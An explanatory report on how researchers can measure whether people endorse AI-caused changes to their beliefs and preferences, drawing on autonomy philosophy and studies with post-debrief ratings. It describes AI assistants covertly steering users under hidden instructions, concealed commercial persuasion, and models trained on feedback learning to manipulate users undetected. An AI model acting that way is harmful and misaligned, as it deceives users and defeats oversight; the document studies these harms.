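# Measuring whether people endorse the changes AI makes to their beliefs and preferences

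## What it means to endorse a change made by AI

AI assistants change what people believe and what they want. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom or a ballot measure often comes away with a different view. In many cases she would accept the change if she understood how it happened, and in some she would not. Endorsement is a person's considered acceptance of a change in her own beliefs or preferences and of the way it came about. Researchers can't observe endorsement directly, so they measure proxies they hope will track it, such as the rating a person gives after learning how her view changed. These proxies can fail in different ways.

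### Beliefs, preferences and influence

A belief change is a change in what a person thinks is true, or in how sure she is of it. A preference change is a change in what she wants, or in how much she values one good relative to another. Her support for a policy usually depends on both her beliefs about what the policy will do and her preferences about those effects.

A change in a belief or preference has a direction and a size, and a yes-or-no question can miss both. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes users who kept their stance but became more or less sure of it, in line with the AI's suggestion, and others whose belief moved away from the suggestion. Counting only how many people accepted the AI's answer would have missed these shifts.

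Influence is anything an AI system does that changes a person's beliefs, preferences or choices, whether or not anyone intended it. The term is neutral, covering both a correct answer about a drug's side effects and a lie about them. The effect of an influence is the difference between what the person thinks now and what she would have thought without it. This is hard to measure because people's views also change for other reasons. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a person's starting position makes a poor baseline, since people change without any manipulation and many of the changes are good. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes a comparison with a baseline in its formal limit on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences.

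Carroll and colleagues also set out four axes along which accounts of manipulation differ: incentives (whether changing people earns the system more reward in training), intent (whether its behaviour amounts to planning for that effect), covertness (how unaware the person is of the attempt) and harm. Under the most recent definition they found, harm depends on whether the person would have been better off without the attempt.

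Most of this describes the system or the outcome. Endorsement is the judgment of the person affected, which can differ from an assessment of either. She might reject an open and harmless attempt to persuade her, or accept a covert one once she learns of it.

### The rent-cap case

In an invented example, a city is about to vote on a rent cap, and a user rates her support for it at 70 on a 100-point scale. She then discusses the proposal with an assistant on a housing website. The company behind the site has secretly told the assistant to argue against the cap. Afterward, she rates her support at 30. Without the conversation she would have stayed at 70, so the assistant caused the whole 40-point drop. The arguments she read may or may not have been sound.

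In the preference version, the same user is choosing between two jobs, one of them close to her parents and sister. A recruiter for the distant employer has given the assistant a similar hidden instruction. Over several weeks of conversation, she comes to care less about living near her family, though she may not have acquired any false beliefs.

AI companies permit arrangements like this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, includes an example in which a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, the answer that OpenAI marks as compliant argues against the policy. OpenAI comments that the user may not know that the developer has overridden the neutral default, and adds that its usage policies forbid some forms of intentional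 deception.

### Four things that look like endorsement

The user in the rent-cap case may rate her conversation highly because the assistant was patient, it answered everything she asked, and she enjoyed talking to it. That rating reflects her satisfaction with what she saw of the conversation, and she didn't see the instruction. A dissatisfied user can also endorse a change. Someone can leave irritated by an assistant that corrected a long-held error and, after a week's thought, be glad of the correction.

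Suppose instead that a month later she still puts her support at 30. This shows that the change lasted, but not that she would accept how it happened, because a good argument and an unnoticed omission can both have lasting effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tracked people's moral ratings at three points in time in a condition aimed at stricter judgments, one aimed at more lenient judgments, and a control. The changes lasted, which the researchers found alarming. A person may also fully endorse an argument but drift back to her old view because she has forgotten the argument.

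Failure to object is even weaker evidence of endorsement, since a person has to notice an influence before she can object to it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites user research in which people saw some manipulative chatbot behaviours as ordinary assistance. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who is unaware of an influence cannot consent to it and may fail to resist it even if she does not want it. Making people aware of the influence does not fully solve the problem. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites an earlier experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even though they had been explicitly warned about the bias. If people don't object after a warning, they may agree with the change, or the warning may not have helped.

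Absence of regret is the hardest of the four to separate from endorsement. In the preference version, the user takes the distant job, sees her sister twice a year and does not mind, but minding would require the preference she has lost. Regret also depends on how things turn out. If her father falls ill, she may regret the move and still think the conversations that led to it were fair.

### The belief, the method and the aim

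Even a direct question ("do you accept what happened?") can be ambiguous, because the user has three separate things to accept. The first is the new belief that the rent cap is a bad idea. The second is the method that produced this belief, which here includes a concealed instruction and perhaps a slanted choice of evidence. The third is the influencer's aim, here a housing company's wish to see the cap defeated.

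She may approve of some parts of the change and not others. She might say that the arguments hold up and that she will vote against the cap, but that she is angry about how she came to that view. Or, if she had asked an assistant for the strongest case against the cap, she might approve of the method and the aim but still think the conclusion is wrong. Under the definition above, endorsement requires accepting both the new belief and the way it came about, including the aim, because the aim explains what the assistant included and left out. A study that records only one overall rating can't show whether the person was judging the belief, the method or the aim.

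Some people object to AI even trying to change users' views. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Their reasons were broadly that they wanted to make their own decisions and wanted the AI to be unbiased. Researchers got the 18% figure by coding what respondents wrote, so the other 82% may not have raised the issue.

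### What developers have written

Two large developers have published standards relevant to endorsement, and they approach it differently. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model, Claude. It appeals several times to hypothetical judgments, meaning what a person would think rather than what they have actually decided. Acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those "that a person would endorse on reflection". Deception is the attempt to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. The document defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and treats it as a red flag if Claude expects the person to be upset on learning of the influence.

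OpenAI's main rule concerns the assistant's conduct and does not depend on what the user would say afterwards. The assistant must never steer the user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", which OpenAI says can include concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. OpenAI's stated reason is that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity".

Neither standard immediately settles the rent-cap case. The user would very likely be upset to learn of the instruction, so the case raises Anthropic's red flag. But Anthropic also lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, change its even-handed defaults on political topics, while forbidding them to use "genuinely deceptive tactics that could harm users". Much would depend on what the assistant wrote and left out. OpenAI's wording covers the assistant's own agenda, and here the agenda is the developer's.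 OpenAI is stricter about its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use system messages, the hidden instructions that frame a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT.

Both companies present these texts as statements of intent and acknowledge that their models may not live up to them. Checking a model against what a person "would endorse on reflection" requires a way to find out what they would endorse.

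### The available proxies

Researchers have several proxies for endorsement, which differ in who judges the change, when they judge it, and how much they know. Some depend on debriefing, which means telling study participants afterward what the researchers did to them and why.

| Proxy | Who judges | When | With what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-debrief rating | The person influenced | After debriefing | What the researchers disclosed about the influence and its purpose |
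| Delayed re-evaluation | The person influenced | Days, weeks or months later | Whatever she has learned and thought since, with or without a debriefing |
| Prior consent | The person who is to undergo the influence, or who only imagines it (hypothetical consent) | Beforehand | A description of the influence |
| Informed counterfactual judgment | The person influenced | Afterwards, about what she would have accepted at the time | The relevant facts that she lacked then |
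| Third-party assessor | A person or model that did not undergo the influence | Usually afterwards | A record of the conversation, plus any background the researchers supply |
| Accuracy test | Whoever checks the resulting belief against the evidence | Once there is evidence to check it against | Facts about the subject of the belief; the person's own verdict plays no part |

Every row has a limitation. If the user in the rent-cap case is asked beforehand, she judges with her original views intact but must rely on a description. If she is asked after debriefing, she knows about the instruction, but her support has already changed to 30. An outside assessor avoids both problems but may not share her values. The accuracy test works for claims about how rent caps affect the supply of flats, but it is almost useless for the preference version, where there may be no false belief to find.

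### When a proxy carries information

Call an influence acceptable if the person would endorse it with a full understanding of it, and unacceptable if she would not. A proxy returns a verdict, "endorsed" or "not endorsed", and the verdict can be wrong. How much an "endorsed" verdict should move an observer depends on a ratio:

P(endorsed if acceptable) ÷ P(endorsed if unacceptable)

By Bayes' rule, multiplying the initial odds that the influence was acceptable by this ratio gives the odds after the verdict. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same no matter how many people say yes.

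Suppose that half of 1,000 influences are acceptable, so the starting probability that any one of them is acceptable is 50%. If, under one proxy, people endorse 90% of the acceptable influences and 80% of the unacceptable ones, they endorse 450 acceptable influences and 400 unacceptable ones. Learning that an influence was endorsed then raises the probability that it is acceptable by three points, to about 53% (450 of 850). If a better proxy keeps the first rate at 90% but lowers the second to 30%, people endorse 450 acceptable influences and 150 unacceptable ones, and the probability rises to 75% (450 of 600).

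The first proxy yields an endorsement rate of 85% and the second a rate of 60%. A study that reported only those rates would make the first, uninformative proxy look more reassuring. A refusal to endorse is also more informative under the second proxy, where it lowers the probability that the influence was acceptable from 50% to 12.5%, compared with about 33% under the first.

The share of influences that are acceptable to begin with also matters. If it is only one in five, an influence endorsed on the better proxy still has only about a 43% chance of being acceptable.

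The two probabilities are hard to estimate because doing so requires influences whose acceptability is already known. Researchers could construct clear examples, such as a fabricated statistic, which nearly everyone would reject on learning it was fabricated, and a plain, complete summary of the evidence. But the rates from these clear cases may not carry over to unclear ones like the rent cap. A general tendency to say yes could raise the second probability. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking someone whether an AI system changed her behaviour can predispose her to answer that it did. The second probability could also rise if the influence changed the standards by which she now judges the influence.

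The same arithmetic applies to the thumbs-up button in a chat window, where it matters beyond research because approval is easy to collect and developers can train models to earn more of it. A user may approve of a conversation that leaves her less able to judge for herself, and training on her approval then rewards whatever produced it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) showed in simulated experiments that language models trained this way can learn to manipulate particular users into giving positive feedback, and that standard evaluations may not detect it. Because the experiments used simulated users and 2024 models, they provide little evidence of how often this happens in products today. But when a model learns to make unacceptable influences agreeable, users become more likely to approve of them, so the harder a developer trains for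 approval, the less informative it becomes. OpenAI has said it intends to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", so it needs a measure of benefit that stays reliable when models are trained on it.

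## What philosophical theories of autonomy ask of an endorsement

The user who spent several weeks talking over two job offers came to care less about living near her family. If she now says she accepts the change, a researcher still has to decide how much weight to give her answer, which depends on what makes a preference a person's own. Philosophers have argued about this since the early 1970s under the name of personal autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act on one's desires, from autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic.

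Some philosophers hold that authenticity depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together now, while others hold that it also depends on how she came to have them. The disagreement matters for measurement because a rating collected today can record how her attitudes fit together but not where they came from. Most of this literature is about desires and values, so it applies better to the job case than to the rent cap case, where much of the question is whether the user's new beliefs are true.

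### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some first-order desire. Frankfurt used "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

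A person can want to have a desire without wanting it to move them to act, so a second-order desire need not be a second-order volition. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them, but does not want the craving to make him take the drug. Similarly, the user might be glad to miss her parents less and still not want that to decide which job she takes. Asking her only whether she is happy with how she feels would not reveal this.

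Frankfurt's best-known example has three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it and loses every time. Because he wants his desire to abstain to win, he can say that the craving moving him is not his own, even though it is one of his desires. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it weakened. He could not stop even if he wanted to, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants this desire to move him and has thereby made it his own.

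For Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own when she identifies with it by forming a second-order volition in its favour. This standard is easy to meet in one respect, since he allowed that people can form these volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. One could also ask whether she wants to have that volition, whether she wants to have that further want, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to the person's satisfaction with her motives, meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance.

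Like the wanton addict, a person may have no attitude at all toward a desire that has changed, but a survey scale running from "reject" to "endorse" will still record a number for her, as if she had one.

Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, similarly argued that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her, but he added that the process of identifying must meet procedural constraints. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he called this requirement procedural independence. A person has it when nothing has subverted her capacity to reflect on her motives, as hypnotic suggestion or manipulation would. An education that sharpened her critical faculties also influences her, but it does not take away her procedural independence.

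By 1988 Dworkin had also changed his mind about identification. He now thought autonomy depended on the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a motive, and to try to change the motive if one does not. On this version, the user could dislike her new indifference to distance and still be autonomous, provided she could question it and try to change it.

Procedural independence concerns how a person reflects, whatever she concludes. Someone who decides after reflection to do whatever her doctor tells her can still have it. Some philosophers also require substantive independence, so that a person living under someone else's command is not autonomous even if she freely chose the arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that this requirement would limit autonomy to people whose way of life the theorist finds acceptable.

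The word "identify" is also ambiguous. It can mean acknowledging that a trait is part of oneself or approving of the trait. The same entry points out that neither meaning works well, because people can acknowledge an addiction as part of themselves, and they disapprove of many traits that are authentic. A low approval rating is therefore weak evidence that a desire isn't the person's own. For example, someone who has been stubborn all her life may never have liked being stubborn.

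### Implanted endorsements

Someone who can implant a desire can presumably also implant a second-order volition in favour of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) raises this as an objection to every theory on which present coherence is enough for autonomy. It adds that a manipulator could even make a person's endorsements highly responsive to reasons, so testing whether she can argue for her new values would not reveal the manipulation.

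Frankfurt seems to have been willing to accept the consequence. In a footnote, he imagined that another person had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concluded that both might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. The footnote covers only an implanted craving, but in the main text Frankfurt wrote that another agent could be responsible for a person's having free will, which for him depends on second-order volitions.

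Dworkin does not have to accept this, because an implanted endorsement lacks procedural independence. But he does have to say which influences subvert reflection and which improve it, and the entry on personal autonomy warns that this line is very hard to draw without relying on the idea of autonomy it was meant to explain. *Disputing Autonomy* (Anderson 2008) calls theories like Frankfurt's structural and theories like Dworkin's procedural, and counts John Christman and Alfred Mele among the proceduralists. Both tried to say what a good history would be.

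### Christman's two tests

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, defined autonomy with respect to a desire by the person's own attitude to how the desire developed. She is autonomous if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must also not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

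For the user, the test depends on what she would have done if, in the third week, a friend had shown her the recruiter's instruction and a list of what the assistant had played up and played down each evening. Her new preference fails if she would have tried to stop the change, and is her own if she would have read it all with a clear head and carried on. Christman's condition therefore does not rule out influence merely because it is covert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that hidden influence looks like a threat to autonomy because, if autonomy requires critical self-reflection, a person cannot reflect on an influence she does not notice. Christman's "had she attended" supplies the missing reflection hypothetically, by considering how she would have responded if she had noticed the influence.

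The 1991 condition gives an implausible result for a boy whose parents made him take piano lessons. He paid attention to the process and resisted it every week, but at thirty he has built his life around music. The condition implies that his love of music isn't autonomous.

Christman put the requirement differently in *The Politics of Persons* (2009). If the person reflected critically on the attitude in light of how she came to have it, she would not be alienated from it. Alienation here is stronger than disapproval, because she would have to feel and judge that the attitude could not be part of an acceptable account of her own life. The reflection must be undistorted and give the same result in a variety of conditions. The pianist easily meets this requirement, because he can resent the lessons without wanting to give up music.

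The 1991 test uses the attitude the person would have had while the change was under way, when she still had many of her old values. The 2009 test uses the attitude she would have afterward, knowing the history but judging it by whatever values she has now. The later test is more favorable to people who grew into something they once resisted, but it is also easier for a thorough manipulator to beat.

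### Ann and Beth

Mele (1995), in *Autonomous Agents*, describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he has psychologists find out which values make Ann so productive, then has brainwashers secretly install those values in Beth and remove her competing values. Beth now works as Ann does and enjoys it as much. When she reflects on her priorities, she reaches the conclusions Ann would reach and fully endorses her new life.

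The argument from this pair can be set out in steps:

1. After the brainwashing, Ann and Beth are alike in their present values, in their attitudes toward those values, and in what they would conclude on reflection.
2. Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth is not.
3. If those present features were sufficient for autonomy, two people who shared them could not differ in whether they were autonomous.
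4. So those present features are not sufficient.
5. Endorsing one's values is one of them, so present endorsement is not sufficient either.

The third step follows from what "sufficient" means. The first is a stipulation, but it can be disputed. If the brainwashers left Beth's memories alone, she remembers wanting a different life and Ann does not. Some theorists of present structure give weight to long-term plans and commitments, and they could say that Beth's memories and abandoned plans make her present structure different from Ann's. Mele could change the story so that the brainwashers alter her memories too, but then Beth also has false beliefs about her past, and a reader may be reacting to those. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which rests on the judgment that something is wrong with Beth's ownership of her values and not only with the dean's behaviour.

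Beth's case separates the theories more clearly than the user's does. She passes Frankfurt's test but fails Dworkin's. She also fails Christman's 1991 test, because the old Beth had already rejected the dean's arguments and would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them. Christman's 2009 test is harder to apply. If Beth learns what was done to her and is still glad of her new life, she is not alienated from it. Christman could reply that the installed values distort her reflection, but that is true only if the values aren't her own, which is what the test is supposed to decide.

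Mele's own condition concerns how a person came to have a value. Roughly, a value is not autonomous if other people produced it by bypassing the person's capacities for control over her mental life, she cannot in practice shed it, she did not arrange the bypassing herself, and she has never had other values of her own that would support her identifying with it. Unlike Beth, a man who pays a hypnotist to remove his fear of flying has arranged the bypassing himself, so the condition does not apply to him.

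The brainwashers subjected Beth to what the entry on manipulation calls global manipulation, the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mind. Ordinary manipulation includes guilt trips, exaggeration and nagging, and according to the entry few people have explored how the two are connected. One case in which someone endorses a value without holding it autonomously is enough for Mele's argument, however far-fetched the case is. But we can infer little from it about how often this happens in ordinary life. The user read arguments, thought about them, and kept nearly all of her old values, which she can still use to judge the new one.

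### The case for present structure

Those who think only present structure matters can reject the second step and say that Beth is now autonomous. In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), Frankfurt wrote that it is irrelevant how a person's identifications with the springs of her action were caused. One reason to agree with him is that nobody chooses the causes of her own values. Ann's love of work may have come from anxious parents or an inspiring teacher. If causes beyond a person's control disqualify Beth's values, they seem to disqualify Ann's too. Mele can answer that Beth's values are disqualified because their cause bypassed her ability to weigh and resist it, whereas Ann could weigh and resist what her parents told her. This difference is real for an adult but much smaller for a child of four, and many values go back that far.

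A structuralist can also explain the intuition about Beth without denying that her values are hers. The dean did her a terrible wrong by destroying a way of life she had chosen, but that does not mean she is now living by someone else's values. If her colleagues dismissed her present wishes and had the brainwashers change her back against her will, they would be doing to her what the dean did.

Historical theories also have difficulty accounting for the passage of time. After Beth has spent thirty contented years doing philosophy, it seems strange to say that her devotion to it is still the dean's rather than her own. If it has become her own, one explanation is that something later in her history made up for the earlier part, and a historical theory then has to say what that was and how it did so. The other is that her settled present attitude is enough, which historical theories deny.

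Sarah Buss questions whether manipulation undermines autonomy at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulators do not take away their targets' ability to choose and usually rely on it. She adds that an autonomous person would not always reject manipulation, since people often use a good deal of it in cultivating romantic love. One could reply that false beliefs and pressure reduce a person's autonomy by making her less able to achieve the ends she has chosen. Buss's argument is more convincing for the recruiter than for the dean, because the dean left Beth with no competing values to choose from.

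### Preferences that adapt

A change in someone's preferences can go wrong even without a villain like the one in Beth's case. Jon Elster discussed such cases in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which a person stops wanting what she cannot have, without being aware of the process. He distinguished it from character planning, in which someone deliberately changes her desires to fit what is possible.

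In a variant of the job case, there is no recruiter, and the only job available is far from the user's family. Over several weeks she finds that living near her parents and sister matters less than she used to think. Nobody planned the change or lied to her, and she is content with it.

Frankfurt would count the preference as hers if she identifies with it. For Dworkin, the answer depends on whether the process subverted her capacity to reflect, which wishful thinking can do without anyone else's help. Christman's 1991 test could go either way, because if she had watched her attachment fade, she might have been horrified, or relieved that the move was going to hurt less. Mele's condition probably does not apply, even if one reads it to cover bypassing that nobody carried out, because she can still shed the preference and may do so the day a local employer calls.

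Elster proposed a test for whether a preference is an adaptation to losing an option. If the preference changes back when the option returns, it was probably an adaptation, whereas a preference learned from experience tends to stay. He also argued that if a person was free to do otherwise, she cannot want what she does simply because she had no choice. Neither idea depends on asking her whether she approves of what she wants.

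Oppressive upbringing raises the same problem over a lifetime. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, a conference paper on willing slaves and deferential housewives, proposes checking the procedural conditions in a person's past, present and future, without banning any particular choice. Software can also change preferences without anyone intending it. The entry on manipulation describes an algorithm that tries different designs and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, and raises the question of whether such unintended influence counts as manipulation. Elster's cases suggest that the user's autonomy may not depend on whether it does.

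### What each theory would have a researcher measure

For the original job case, with the recruiter's hidden instruction, the theories lead to different studies.

| Theory | Kind of evidence | What a researcher would collect |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Present rating | Whether the user wants her weaker concern for living near family to guide her choice |
| Dworkin | Present rating and a record of the history | The same answer, plus the conversations, checked for anything that subverted her capacity to reflect |
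| Christman (1991) | Judgment about the process | Whether she would have resisted the change had she seen the instruction while it was happening |
| Christman (2009) | Judgment about the new preference in light of its history | Whether she feels alienated from the preference once she knows how she got it, asked in several settings |
| Mele | Record of the history | What she valued before, how the assistant changed it, whether she arranged this, and whether she could change back |
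| Elster | Record of how her preferences follow her options | Whether she still prefers the distant job when a better one near her family comes up |

A study built on Frankfurt's theory would be the easiest to run, and it would not need a debriefing. On that theory, if the user wholeheartedly wants to be moved by her new preference, it is hers whether or not she knows about the recruiter. She still has to report her own attitudes correctly, and Wakeman, in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, doubts that first-person reports can establish that people have the second-order states Frankfurt describes. Even an accurate report would cover only part of endorsement as defined earlier, which includes accepting how the change came about.

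Christman's 1991 condition corresponds to an informed counterfactual judgment. After the conversations have changed her, the user has to say what she would have done in week three. A researcher could avoid this problem by interrupting a random half of the participants midway, showing them the instruction, and counting how many try to undo or stop the change. This measures the group's rate of resistance, but not how any particular uninterrupted participant would have responded. The 2009 condition is closer to a post-debrief rating followed by delayed re-evaluation, because reflection has to give the same result under different conditions.

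Mele's theory gives the user's own verdict the smallest role. Ann and Beth would give identical ratings on any scale, so a researcher could tell them apart only by looking at a record of how they came to hold their values. Such a record is easier to get for a chatbot's influence than for a childhood's, because the transcripts and the hidden instruction exist in writing. But the transcripts don't include what the user valued before the first conversation, so a researcher has to ask her beforehand.

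## Ratings given after the influence has been disclosed

The user who talked over two job offers never saw the recruiter's instruction, so her opinion of her new preference can't take it into account. A researcher can show her the instruction and ask her again. This post-debrief rating is easy to collect, but she gives it after the conversation has already changed her.

### The procedure

In the fullest version, researchers record a person's view, expose her to the influence, measure her view again, disclose what they did and why, and then take a final measure. The user in the rent-cap case gives her support for the cap as 70 before the conversation and 30 after it. She then reads the housing company's instruction and gives a third number. How much of the change she has kept is a simple fraction:

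retained share = (rating after disclosure − starting rating) ÷ (rating after the conversation − starting rating)

If her rating goes back up to 45, the share is (45 − 70) ÷ (30 − 70), or about 0.63. A share of 1 means the disclosure made no difference to her view, and a share of 0 means it undid the change. The share becomes erratic when the conversation barely changed someone's rating, so it is safer to compute it from group averages. It also measures only where her belief ended up, not what she thinks of how it changed.

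People often answer the same question a little differently the second time, even if they have learned nothing new in between. A careful study would therefore include a group that answers twice without any disclosure. Without that group, researchers could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the disclosure.

Disclosures also differ in how much they reveal. A researcher might say only that the assistant had a hidden aim, or might also show the instruction, mark the sentences that served that aim and supply the arguments the assistant left out. If the user learns only that a housing company was behind the assistant, she knows to be suspicious but doesn't know which of its claims to doubt.

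Disclosing information in stages can show which information matters. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion chatbot called Day. In interviews afterwards, the researchers discussed moments that stood out to participants, then had them look at other people's chats, and finally revealed the conversational strategies built into Day. If someone's opinion of the chatbot changes only at the last stage, the strategies are the likely reason. But each stage also affects the next, and a person who has just spent half an hour looking for signs of steering may react more strongly to learning the strategies than someone who hasn't.

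### What the question is about

Two studies can debrief people in the same way but measure different things if people rate a choice in one study and the adviser, the hidden aim or the changed belief in the other.

| Object of the question | Possible wording | What a favourable answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The choice | Will you still vote against the cap? | Whether she minds anything about the conversation |
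| The adviser or its advice | Was the assistant's advice accurate and helpful? | Whether she accepts the hidden instruction |
| The hidden aim | Was it morally wrong of the company to want you to oppose the cap? | Whether she accepts the concealment, or her new belief |
| The changed belief | Knowing all this, do you accept that your support fell from 70 to 30? | Whether the conversation is still shaping her answer |

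*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about an AI assistant's hidden aim. In the study, 1,035 people asked the assistant for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing and data privacy. In some conditions the assistant had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful (such as making the user dependent on it) or prosocial. Participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation, and the researchers debriefed them at the end.

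Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) adapted this design in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. After revealing the hidden incentive, they asked participants whether it was morally wrong, a question they credit to the earlier design. The answers are judgments about the influencer, and would not settle whether participants endorse the changes in their own beliefs. A lonely participant might come to believe more strongly that AI can provide emotional support, then learn that the assistant was trying to make her dependent. She could call that incentive wrong and still think the belief is true, perhaps because the conversation did comfort her. A participant whose assistant had a prosocial incentive could approve of the aim but resent the secrecy.

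Some questions cover two things at once. Smith and colleagues also asked whether learning about the hidden incentive had changed people's opinion of "the agent and/or the information it provided". A high score could come from someone who now distrusts the assistant but still believes everything it told her, or from someone who now distrusts both the assistant and its information.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

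Asking about a choice has the advantage that researchers can attach money to it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States each pick a book to receive after the study, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software secretly selected a random fifth of the books shown to each participant to be sponsored, so on average the sponsored books suited the participant no better than the others.

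The experiment had five conditions. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five leading models of the time. For the first chat group, the assistant listed sponsored books first but described all the books neutrally. For the second, it was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third group got the same persuasion, along with an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels. For the fourth, the assistant was instructed to hide what it was doing.

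Under active persuasion, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% under search placement and 20% expected by chance. The labels and warning lowered the share under persuasion to 55.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Concealment lowered it to 40.7% but made the persuasion harder to detect. Even without concealment, only 22.3% of the persuasion group reported noticing any bias, so most of them learned of it from the debriefing.

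Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a $1 bonus. The researchers told them the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the same choice again. The second answer decided what each person would get. (The researchers later had to pay out the price of the eBooks in cash, but they learned this only after collecting the data, so participants chose in the belief that they would receive a book.)

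After the debriefing, the share keeping the book fell in every condition, although the drop in the search condition was small and not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues had predicted before the study that the debriefing would not change these decisions.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after | Switched from book to cash | Switched from cash to book |
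|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 | 5 |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 | 1 |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 | 5 |
| Chat, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 | 3 |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 | 3 |

The drop was about 5 points in each persuasion condition, 3.2 points when the chatbot only placed sponsored books first, and 1.2 points under search. The gap between active persuasion and search is about 4 points with a standard error of roughly 1.7, so it is probably real. The gap between search and simple placement in a chat is 2 points, which could easily be chance. The data are therefore stronger evidence that people react to learning about persuasion than that they react to learning about sponsored results in a chat.

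### How large the drop really was

The 5-point drop, which Salvi and colleagues call modest, is an average over everyone in the condition, including people who had not chosen a sponsored book and so had less to reconsider. In the main persuasion condition, 26 people gave up their book and 5 moved the other way, a net loss of 21 out of 404. If all of that loss came from the 247 people who had picked a sponsored book, the drop among them was 8.5 points.

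Some of the people who picked a sponsored book would have done so without the persuasion, since 26.8% picked one in the chat condition with placement only. Subtracting that share leaves about 34% of the persuasion group whose choice the assistant plausibly changed. If the drop occurred entirely among them, their ratings fell by about 15 points.

These figures depend on the assumption that the whole drop came from people who had chosen a sponsored book. The published results don't confirm this, because the supplement breaks the drop down by condition but not by whether the person's own book was sponsored. In the placement-only chat, a net 13 people gave up their book and 108 had chosen a sponsored one, so the same assumption gives a drop of 12 points. It would be slightly odd if people whom nobody had tried to persuade reacted at least as strongly as those who got the full sales pitch. The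 counts are too small to rule this out, but it is at least as likely that some of those who switched had never chosen a sponsored book.

The $1 offer also dilutes the effect in a way that can be measured directly. About 62% of the persuasion group had taken the dollar before the debriefing, so they had no book to give up, however angry they were about the persuasion. Of the 152 people who had first kept their book, 26 (17%) rejected it after the debriefing, compared with 10 of 133 (about 8%) in the search group. Most people stood by their choice, but those who could give up their book did so about twice as often after persuasion as after search.

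### Endorsement, indifference or attachment

Salvi and colleagues argue that the persuasion produced real conviction, since people backed their choices at about the same rate in all five conditions and mostly still did after the debriefing. If the assistant had only pressured them into those choices, they would have been more likely to take the cash.

That argument is reasonable, but a reader can keep the book without accepting the persuasion. The catalogue came from lists of the best books of the past two decades, and the assistant's search tool returned the five that best matched each request. A reader who asks for a thriller and is offered five well-liked ones may not care much which she gets. Learning that the assistant pushed one of them gives her little reason to swap it for a dollar. Steering that does her almost no harm is easy to tolerate, so the result is a poor guide to the job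 case, where the assistant changed something she cared about deeply.

Participants may also keep the book because they are attached to a decision they have already made. They had picked the book and told the researchers they preferred it to the dollar, and a few minutes later they faced the same question. Many people dislike reversing themselves so quickly. To estimate how much this matters, researchers could wait until after the debriefing to offer half the participants the choice between the book and the dollar, so that they have no earlier answer to defend.

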